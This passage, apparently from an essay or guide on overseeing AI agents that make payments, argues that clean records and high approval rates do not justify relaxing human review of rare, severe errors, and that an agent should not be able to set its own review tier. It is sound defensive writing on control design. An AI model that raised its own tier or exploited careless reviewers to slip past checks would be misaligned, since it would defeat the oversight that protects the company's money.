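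For transfers to new payees, where the break-even rate was 1 in 4,700, the same calculation requires a clean record of about 20,000 transfers. A company that makes ten a month would need more than 160 years. A clean record therefore can't justify dropping the check for rare and severe errors, and a criminal could cause one at any time. Only a change to the action itself, such as a cap that makes the worst loss small or a reliable way to recover the money, should move it to a lower level of checking.

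A high approval rate doesn't justify moving an action to a lower tier, since careless reviewers approve almost everything. If reviewers can't keep up, the company should narrow the category of actions that need review or slow the agent. The agent shouldn't be able to change its own tier, just as a bank clerk shouldn't be able to raise her own wire limit.
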